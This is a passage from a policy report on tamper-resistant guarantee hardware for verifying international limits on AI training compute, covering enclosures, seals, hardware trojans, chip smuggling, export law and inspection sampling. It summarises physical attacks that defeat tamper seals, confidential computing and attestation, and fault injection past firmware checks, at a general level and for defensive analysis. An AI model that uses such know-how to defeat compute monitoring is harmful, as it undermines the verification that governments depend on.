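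Repairs may be the most awkward problem in practice. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. A technician who opens an enclosure to replace a part may have to break the same seals as an intruder, and a state could use routine maintenance as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne would therefore like to keep enclosures closed permanently, or at least control technicians' access.

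### Enclosing a chip, a tray or a rack

The size of the enclosure affects all of these problems. Meta's figures allow a rough comparison of how often different sizes would need opening. Across 16,000 chips, 466 interruptions in 54 days come to about 0.2 per chip per year. Many interruptions would not require a physical repair, so suppose that one in ten does. If repairs are independent and happen at a steady rate of $r = 0.02$ per chip per year, an enclosure with $n$ chips has a probability of

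$$P = e^{-rn}$$

of staying closed for a year. The table applies this to Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Blackwell accelerators with four in each tray.

| Enclosure | AI chips inside | Chance of a year without opening | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 98% | Protection can start early in the supply chain; tampering probably needs advanced laboratory tools | Must fit each chip design closely; all links to other chips need protection |
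| Server tray | 4 | 92% | Can use standard dimensions, so it is easier to add to existing equipment | Fast links between trays cross the boundary |
| Rack | 72 | 24% | Fast links among the 72 chips stay inside; less work to adapt to each chip | One successful break-in exposes 72 chips; a larger surface leaves more room for flaws |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed repair rate, and newer chips may fail more or less often than the H100, but the figures do show how quickly the maintenance problem grows. Spare capacity could prevent most openings. Under the same assumptions, a rack that can keep working after losing four accelerators would have a 98% chance of staying closed for a year. Petrie and Aarne think such failures are easier to tolerate in the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes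 between others. Spare accelerators would not help if a switch or a cooling pump failed.

Designers could also put small enclosures inside a larger one. An intruder who got into the rack would still have to open each chip's casing, and the outer wall would make it hard to bring tools close enough. The most extreme option is to treat the whole data centre as the enclosure. That would need little new hardware, but every technician would work inside the security boundary.

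### Devices at FIPS 140 level 4

The American standard FIPS 140 is still the best-known public test of such enclosures, and the IBM 4758 met an early version of it. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4 in April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines.

*Certificate #4558* from NIST, the American standards agency, gives IBM's 4770 cryptographic card an overall rating of level 4 under FIPS 140-2. The sec-certs database of security certificates shows the same rating for the 4769 in its entry *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. Both certificates were set to expire on 21 September 2026. The shared date suggests an administrative deadline and is not evidence that anyone has broken either device. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932*, the ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines has a level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when it detects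 physical tampering.

The ENFORCER line is relevant to AI chips because it protects more than a small card. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines*, which uses the vendor's own description, presents the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first server suitable for cloud use with a level 4 certificate. If so, designers already know how to seal a box roughly the size of a server tray. An AI tray would be harder to seal because its four accelerators alone could produce 4,800 watts of heat.

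Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. This is some evidence that the devices are strong, but weaker evidence that they would withstand a state, because an intelligence service that could open one would have good reason to keep it secret. A testing laboratory also has limited time and money, whereas a state that owns thousands of identical devices can ruin many of them while it practises. The abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, raises this concern about flexHEG, warning that existing protections have limits when an attacker has unlimited time with the hardware.

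Based on public evidence, Petrie and Aarne think that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that states probably can defeat them, at an unknown cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also consider protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours that the American government has done more advanced work on hardware security, but a secret design would be of little use to a rival that needs to trust it.

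The commercial devices have a similar problem. Their makers publish little about how the enclosures work, because secrecy makes an attacker's job harder. Treaty partners would want to examine the design for hidden weaknesses, but every state that examined it would also learn how to attack it. This conflict hardly arises with a formally verified program, because publishing the code and proof doesn't weaken the proof.

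### Seals that show tampering

The seals that Petrie and Aarne would borrow from nuclear monitoring are meant to leave evidence that someone got in, not to keep anyone out. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to remove it and then replace or restore it without the inspector noticing.

The evidence on seals is discouraging. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent about 15 years testing them. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported on the first 94 seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) then examined 198 more and demonstrated 289 attacks. Low-tech methods quickly defeated every seal, and the expensive electronic ones were not much better.

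By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports the results for the fastest attack on each seal, carried out by one well-practised person:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

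The team could defeat each of the 244 types of seal within about 30 minutes. Once it had its tools, attacking another seal of the same type cost 62 cents on average. Paying more for a seal hardly helped, as each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) adds that 46 of the types were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards.

The team counted a seal as defeated if the attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure used in the field, but it confirmed only 7% of the attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 34%, it had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement. All the studies are at least 20 years old, and none tested attacks on seals in an AI data centre watched by cameras and guards.

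According to Johnston, about 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people installed or checked the seal. For example, most inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking, and some who used electronic readers trusted the reader even when the seal was obviously damaged. He argued that a modest seal used carefully can work better than a sophisticated one used badly. Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about seals on AI chips, because a state would have to fool inspectors on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators.

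Johnston identified a basic weakness in ordinary seals, which is that they have to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives. An intruder can use that time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh counterfeit. His team built prototypes that work the other way round. They store a secret showing that nobody has tampered with the seal, and erase it at the first sign of intrusion. The intruder then has to guess what was there, and with a four-byte secret the chance of a correct guess is

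$$2^{-32} \approx \frac{1}{4.3\ \text{billion}}.$$

A guarantee processor that erases its signing key uses the same idea, with a key far too long to guess. An inspector could have it sign a fresh message, and a valid signature would show that the key still exists. The test fails if an intruder can copy the key before the sensors react, so even a tamper-evident design may need some of the fast detection that a tamper-responsive one requires.

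### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest widely available product to a guarantee processor. It lets a customer run a program on someone else's server while the processor encrypts the data in memory. The processor also signs a statement about what it is running, which is called attestation. Three recent academic attacks tested how well it holds up against someone with physical access to the server:

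- In the Battering RAM attack, KU Leuven researchers and their colleagues used equipment that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers.
- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke Intel's SGX protection, and Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the equipment for it and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.
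- SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail, with equipment under $1,000, defeated newer Intel and AMD protections and the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

The companies had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that its products are still not meant to withstand them. AMD also published an advisory, according to SecurityWeek. Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, before these results, that Nvidia did not claim its version of confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

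This position is easier to defend for an ordinary cloud service, where the company running the data centre can keep intruders away from the machines. It doesn't help when the company or state running the data centre is the suspected cheat. Losing attestation is particularly serious because a treaty partner would rely on the same kind of signed statement, and a forged one could describe a protected workload that never ran.

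The products are weaker than flexHEG because no sealed enclosure surrounds the circuit board and no sensor erases the keys when someone tampers with it. The processor encrypts its data, but the memory modules sit outside it, exposed on the board. FlexHEG would put the memory and the other components inside the enclosure, so an attacker would have to get through the wall undetected before trying a similar attack. These attacks are therefore poor evidence of how strong a flexHEG enclosure would be.

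These results are much better evidence against leaving the enclosure out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments could begin with software that relies on existing confidential computing, because it is relatively quick to deploy. They think it might be enough for domestic regulation but probably not against sophisticated owners with unrestricted physical access. IFP also warned that without protection in the hardware, there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring. The results support both judgements, and would apply even if every line of the monitoring software were formally verified.

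### When a proof's hardware assumptions fail

A proof about the guarantee processor has the form

$$(A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow S,$$

where $S$ is the security property and each $A_i$ is an assumption, such as the secrecy of the signing key. If a physical attack makes any assumption false, the proof is still valid mathematics, but it no longer tells anyone whether $S$ is true.

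Even if the code that enforces the update rule has been proved correct, a well-timed electrical disturbance can make an unprotected processor accept firmware that lacks the required signatures. A better proof would not prevent this, because the code contains no mistake.

Designers can make this harder by repeating important checks and comparing the answers. If a disturbance defeats one check with probability $q$, and the checks fail independently, it defeats all $r$ checks with probability $q^r$. With $q = 0.01$ and three checks, that is one in a million. The true probability is higher if one disturbance affects all three checks in the same way. An owner who can retry without limit may also eventually succeed, so the device would need to count failures and treat several in a row as tampering.

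Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority result. Engineers could then prove that the device makes the right decision as long as the part that counts the votes works and no more than one processor is faulty at a time, which is a weaker assumption than that a particular processor never fails. This proof would be more useful against a state because one faulty processor would no longer be enough to invalidate it. Laboratory tests would still be needed to find out whether an attacker can cause matching faults in two processors.

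Redundant processors don't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can produce certificates without running the verified code. A proof can show that the software never reveals the key, but the enclosure has to stop someone from extracting the key from the hardware.

### What a first enclosure would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for the seL4 proof, that would cost $0.6 million to $3 million. The estimate covers development only. It leaves out the cost of fitting enclosures to a state's chips and any attempt to advance the state of the art in hardware security.

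The team would first study how technicians maintain AI data centres, then survey seals, locks and cameras. It would test the most promising combination under realistic conditions and ideally hire an outside red team. Petrie and Aarne want a result data centres could use within one to three years, so they advise against relying on unproven technology. They give tamper resistance a lower priority in this project because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft.

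An enclosure strong enough to stop a state in open breach would be a separate project, and there is no comparable estimate for it. Petrie and Aarne think governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it is feasible. Cost to the operator would be another constraint. Their rough guess is that AI developers might accept cost increases of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. For a $1 billion data centre, that would allow $10 million to $20 million, $50 million or $200 million for the whole flexHEG system, including the enclosures.

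Progress since that estimate has been modest, and TamperSec's enclosures and Ansari's "requires R&D" rating both suggest that the technology is still in development. Private Machines has continued to work with ordinary servers. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that its ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard in September 2025. Even a level 4 certificate for that server would not show whether the same protection can work for AI chips, which produce far more heat, or whether it can disable them in time.

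## Control of chip manufacture and distribution

A secure enclosure protects a processor from later tampering, but it doesn't remove a backdoor added during manufacture. Engineers can prove that a network of gates is correct, but several steps remain before it becomes a finished chip. Software arranges the gates into a physical layout, a factory called a foundry uses a set of masks to print the layout onto silicon, and often another company packages the silicon with its memory and connections. Someone who controls one of these steps could change a circuit so that the processor signs false certificates. The proof would still be correct for the original design, but it wouldn't apply to the altered chip.

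One such change can affect every chip in a production run at almost no cost per chip, so Ansari ranks it above physical attack as a threat from states.

Formal verification reduces the number of steps at which someone could tamper with a chip. If engineers prove the final gates equivalent to the original design, a corrupted design tool can't add anything before that point without making the proof fail. Designers also routinely use software to compare the finished layout with the gates. That leaves mainly the foundry, the packaging plant and the transport between them.

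### Who might add a backdoor

The state that owns the chips may want a way around the rules, and may also have helped to design or make the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could try to introduce an enclosure with a hidden weakness against one class of physical attack, or an interlock with circuits that interfere with each other under certain conditions. They think it may be very hard to rule out such weaknesses with confidence. A proof about the design would miss both, because they lie in physical behaviour that the proof assumes to be correct.

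A rival state might want to spy on the owner or sabotage its chips. Petrie and Aarne describe overt sabotage triggered by a signal or a timer, and a subtler kind that introduces unpredictable errors to slow AI development. They compare the subtler kind to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. An owner that fears this could reasonably refuse guarantee hardware altogether, so a remedy has to satisfy the owner as well as its treaty partners.

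### Comparing finished chips with the design

One remedy is to publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The best test of this is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). A red team made four real chips differ from their design files at ten random places each, by adding logic cells (standard blocks of a few transistors) or replacing one kind of cell with another. A blue team then photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for the differences. The table lists the chip generations from older to newer, and a smaller number of nanometres (nm) means smaller features.

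| Manufacturing generation | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. The number of false alarms is manageable. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, 7 of them real changes, and an analyst could check that many images by hand.

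The misses are more worrying, because the blue team found every added cell on all four chips but only three of the six replaced cells at 28 nm. If each replacement independently has a 50% chance of escaping detection, the probability that no part of a backdoor made of $m$ replacements is detected is $2^{-m}$, or about 3% for five. But the red team chose where to make its changes at random, and a real saboteur would choose the changes hardest to see. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which reuses the same published images, warns that auditors relying on this kind of imaging face an immediate risk of missing such changes. More sensitive imaging exists, but it would be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

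AI chips are also far larger than the areas examined in this test. The blue team needed about 36 hours for just under one square millimetre at 28 nm. At that rate, one microscope would take almost three and a half years to cover 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of a leading accelerator, and about 16 days to cover a guarantee processor of 10 square millimetres. This is a strong reason to keep the processor small and separate. Making it on an older production line would also help, since the blue team missed nothing at 40 nm, but the processor would then be slower and could recheck less of the accelerator's work.

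Layer-by-layer imaging destroys the chip (*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, 2015), so inspectors can only scan samples, never the chips that go into service. Scanning a single sample could still reveal a backdoor in the masks if the imaging is good enough, because every chip in the run would carry it. A saboteur could instead alter only a small batch, but would then lose the scale that makes a factory backdoor attractive.

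Other tests leave the chip intact. They measure its power use, for example, and compare it with that of a chip known to be good. According to the 2015 paper, these tests typically miss changes smaller than a thousandth or ten-thousandth of the design. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even at the lower limit a change of 8 million could go unnoticed. Ansari describes a proposed circuit that checks a chip's licence with about 40,000 transistors, and 200 such circuits would fit within that limit. In a guarantee processor with 10 million transistors, the same limit would be around 1,000. A smaller design makes changes easier to detect here too, but not enough, because Puschner and colleagues' red team changed only ten cells per chip.

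Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that a saboteur has no room to add malicious circuitry. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four competing teams with a total of 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm production process against a red team of three. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Reprogrammable logic and several manufacturers

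A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a regular grid of blank logic that has no set function until someone loads a configuration. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on one. Anyone could audit the configuration, and the uniform grid might make physical irregularities easier to spot. Engineers could also switch between configurations that do the same job with different parts of the grid, which would make many backdoors impractical because the manufacturer couldn't predict which part would do the sensitive work.

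With an FPGA, a proof about the configuration covers some of the logic that would otherwise be fixed at the foundry. It doesn't cover the circuits that load the configuration, which the foundry still makes. FPGAs are also generally slower and larger than purpose-built circuits, a drawback if the processor has to encrypt fast network traffic.

The majority vote among three manufacturers' processors, already useful against faults, also protects against a backdoor in one of them. Let $p$ be the probability that one manufacturer's processor has a backdoor. If the three are independent, the probability that at least two have one is

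$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 2.8%, and the real risk of a false certificate would be lower because the two backdoors would have to serve the same state. Voting complements the proof because it can catch a backdoor added in one factory, which the proof can't. The proof is still needed to catch design errors, which voting would miss because all three processors run the same logic.

Independence is hard to arrange, though. Ansari notes that in 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC dominated. Many more companies, including some in China, use older processes, so rivals would have a real choice of manufacturers for a modest processor.

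The parties would also have to agree on a voting rule. If all three processors must approve a certificate, getting a false one approved requires backdoors in all three, but a single bad processor can block a valid one. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may increase this risk of sabotage. Under majority voting, it takes two bad processors to approve a false certificate or block a valid one. Treaty partners would probably prefer unanimity, and the owner would prefer a majority.

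If every processor holds the complete signing key, a backdoor in one is enough to leak it. Designers could avoid this by giving each processor its own key and requiring at least two signatures on each certificate.

### Monitored production

States could also monitor the factories. Ansari describes proposals for production rules like those for medicines, and for a registry that tracks each advanced chip by a unique identifier from the factory to its destruction. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm, which is few enough to monitor. Ansari thinks states could deploy factory monitoring now and achieve full production controls in the near term.

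Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find backdoors. Counting wafers shows how many chips left the building, but inspectors would have to examine the masks to check whether the chips match the design. Foundries guard their processes closely, and monitoring only a state's own plants, or only its rivals', would not reassure that state.

Counting accelerators is useful because someone could divert them before a guarantee processor is attached. Petrie and Aarne point out that diversion is harder if the processor is part of the main chip, since the same masks then produce both. If the processor is retrofitted, accelerators need more protection in the supply chain because each one exists for a while without it.

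*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) left the assembly chain out of scope, with a footnote that mentions detecting and inspecting factories and tracing components in transit. Yet the memo suggests that checking compliance on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. This could be true if everyone already knows the chip is genuine, but knowing that requires somebody to control the assembly chain, and a registry is one obvious way to do so.

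### Chips outside the system

Even a perfect guarantee processor does nothing about chips that don't have one. A state could have such chips because it smuggled them in, bought them before the rules applied or made them itself. The usual measure of this problem is coverage, the percentage of chips that have a guarantee processor, but the number of chips without one can matter more.

Suppose again that a treaty forbids training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and assume that a chip like the H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second during training. A state with $U$ uncovered chips of this kind would reach the limit after

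$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}\,U}\ \text{seconds} \approx \frac{2.9\ \text{million}}{U}\ \text{days}.$$

If a state has a million chips and the system covers 97% of them, the state could use the other 30,000 to break the limit in a little over three months. Formal verification, however thorough, would not change this, because the forbidden run would not use the verified code.

### Smuggling, licensed sales and domestic production

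Public evidence of chip smuggling to China comes largely from prosecutions and investigations, so it can establish only a minimum amount of smuggling. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A November 2025 indictment alleged a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the office of Senator Mike Rounds on reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million.

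If one buyer received $1 billion of these chips at an assumed $40,000 each, it would have 25,000 chips and could pass $10^{26}$ FLOP in about four months. Ansari cites Belfield's view that most assessments find diversion relatively small. Both can be true, because diversion can be small relative to the world's chip sales and still be large relative to a treaty limit.

Legal sales could put many more chips outside the system. By 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted deliveries of the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell to China. If all 880,000 chips had arrived and matched the H200, which has about the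 same computing power as the H100, they could together have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP in just over three days, though about two dozen companies would have shared them. Sales of weaker chips continued, bringing Nvidia $2.4 billion in revenue in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Assessments of China's chipmaking vary widely. Ansari contrasts Shrivastava, who considers it "generations behind" in areas such as the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), with Cheung, who describes domestic chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Belfield expects China to take years, if not decades, to become independent of foreign suppliers. China is still buying a lot of equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the leading lithography machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue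 to come from there.

Domestic production is the hardest part of the chip supply for other countries to control. A seller can refuse to ship accelerators that lack guarantee hardware, but only China can require that hardware in accelerators made in China. Even if China agreed to require it, its treaty partners would have to trust guarantee processors made in Chinese factories or persuade China to install processors they supplied.

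### American export law in late 2026

None of the American measures under discussion requires a guarantee processor. They affect coverage by controlling where chips go and who can use them.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The mechanism could be facility inspections, company statements or signals that locate the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him that it could do the tracking.

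By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law. According to Eastland, the same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia has announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can track the location of its processors.

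Locating a chip can be quite simple in principle. A trusted server sends it a challenge, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds shows that the chip is within

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The reply has to come from the right chip, though, so the method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. It also gives no information about what the chip is computing.

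Inspections would also have weaknesses under the committee's text. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text refers to "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. The text also allows up to a year after enactment before the requirement takes effect.

A separate rule from November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about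 750 H100 or H200 chips. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the threshold is strict compared with the treaty limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also tightens controls on foundries and packaging companies.

Strict controls could reduce the number of uncovered chips that reach China from abroad but increase the number China makes itself. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessively strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion. A ban on selling the most advanced chips to China also prevents suppliers from making guarantee hardware a condition of sale for those chips.

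### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. They allow 1 to 4 years for adding the hardware to all leading designs. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI, is how long an old generation stays useful for frontier development after a new one appears. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the changeover would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for wide deployment. Aarne is an author of both estimates, so they are not independent.

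The second part depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If total computing power multiplies by $g$ each year, every new chip carries the hardware, and no old chips are retired, the share of computing power without the hardware after $t$ years is $g^{-t}$. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year for Nvidia chips. The table compares this with slower growth of 1.5 times a year, which might be closer to the rate for a state that can't buy chips freely.

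| Years after new chips start shipping | Uncovered share at 2.3 times a year | Uncovered share at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |

These shares fall because the total grows, but the old chips keep working. A state that starts with 100,000 uncovered H100s could still reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about a month, however many new chips it adds. Displacement therefore helps most with rules about the frontier, where old chips can't keep up. The state could still use its old chips to break a fixed compute limit until they wear out, leave service or are fitted with guarantee hardware.

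Retrofitting is the obvious answer, and Petrie and Aarne think it may be especially important for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. It could begin years earlier and depends less on the accelerator's manufacturer. But an owner may find it easier to separate the added hardware from the accelerator, and retrofitting can only cover chips that the owner declares or someone else finds.

Ansari argues that governments can require built-in hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the hardware. If so, delaying production by a year for a more complete proof could lose more in coverage than it gains in reliability. Engineers could limit the delay by finalizing the processor's circuit first and finishing the proofs about its updatable firmware during production.

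## Inspections and intelligence

Factory controls and enclosures probably won't stop every attack by a state, so someone may have to examine chips that are already in use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* raised the hope of avoiding human inspections. Less than a year later, Aarne and Petrie thought that states could drop even a registry of chips only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the hardware blocked every violation, and nobody was worried about chips without the hardware. They considered this very unlikely when states first rely on the system, and proposed random on-site inspections of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment.

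Petrie and colleagues present the guarantee processor as a substitute for an inspector whom rival states could never agree on. The processor now needs inspectors to protect it, which partly undoes that idea, but their job would be much narrower. An inspector can check a casing and a serial number without seeing any model, data or code, so a state could accept the visit more easily.

### How many chips to examine

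Suppose the owner has altered a share $f$ of its chips, and an examination recognises an altered chip with probability $d$. A chip drawn at random then reveals the tampering with probability $fd$. If the results are independent, the chance that $n$ chips all fail to reveal it is $(1-fd)^n$, so the chance of detection is

$$P = 1-(1-fd)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be roughly $3/(fd)$.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chips to examine for 95% detection |
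|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 30 |
| 1% | 100% | 300 |
| 1% | 20% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 5% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 15,000 |

If the share of altered chips stays the same, 300 perfect examinations are about as informative for a stockpile of a million chips as for one of 100,000. This helps inspectors when cheating requires many altered chips, but not when one is enough, as with the theft of a model's weights. To have a 95% chance of selecting the one altered chip among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 95,000.

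For seals, $d$ could be low, given how easily Johnston's team defeated them. The examinations may also not be independent. If inspectors miss four altered chips in five through haste or poor light, more examinations help. But the state might have found a method that fools this kind of examination every time. If there is a 20% chance that inspectors know what to look for, and otherwise they recognise nothing, the chance of detection cannot exceed 20%, even if they examine every chip. Using different kinds of examination would help more than adding visits.

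Destructive examination can raise $d$, but imaging 300 guarantee processors at about 16 days each would take one microscope about 13 years, so inspectors would have to look briefly at many devices and take only a few apart.

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one in 1,000 finished devices before delivery, with detailed imaging of some or all of that sample. If a saboteur has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

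$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the tests recognise only half of the compromised devices they examine, the chance of detecting the compromise falls to 39%. A batch of 100 compromised devices would have less than a 10% chance of having any sampled. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state couldn't count on receiving the batch it had compromised.

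### Attacks that leave no marks

A software attack may change nothing that a physical examination can see. In that case $d=0$, and

$$P = 1-(1-0)^n = 0$$

for any number of chips, even if the state has used the flaw on all of them. Inspectors could ask each device to report its firmware and logs, but an attacker who controls the reporting can supply the expected answers. Formal verification contributes something here that more inspectors can't, because it can remove the flaw before anyone uses it.

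Theft of a signing key is almost as hard to detect. Only the device it was stolen from might carry marks, so $f$ is one in 100,000 if there are 100,000 chips.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would need to sample to catch a forbidden training run. Each chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and save a hash of the copy. Random timing prevents the owner from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

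When inspectors sample a chip, they check its serial number, read the saved hashes and look for tampering. The owner must then provide the weights behind each hash and a transcript of the training that led to them. Further checks, which would keep the data confidential, test whether that training would have produced those weights. Inspectors need only one genuine snapshot from a forbidden run to expose it.

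Let $H$ be the size of the run in FLOP, $a$ the FLOP one chip can do in a day, $T$ the length of the run in days and $C$ the number of chips the owner has. If each chip saves $\lambda$ snapshots a day on average, the number of chips to inspect in every period of $T_m$ days is

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln\!\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-\lambda T_m}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}.$$

This is the same sampling formula with more detail. $H/(aT)$ is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing it by $C$ gives the share of chips involved, which corresponds to $f$. $1-e^{-\lambda T_m}$ is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period, and corresponds to $d$. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%.

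Shavit calculated how many samples are needed for a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. The figures are for Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, and the two larger runs are projections for bigger versions of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
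|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Enforcing a treaty limit near $10^{26}$ FLOP would therefore take only about five inspections a month in a country with 100,000 chips. Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system that catches runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The system would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

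The guarantee behind these numbers applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because inspectors can't prove a violation from a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit. They can compensate by halving the threshold they use. A government could spread a run across several companies, so inspectors would have to treat all of a country's chips as one stock. Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, since firmware can't yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling.

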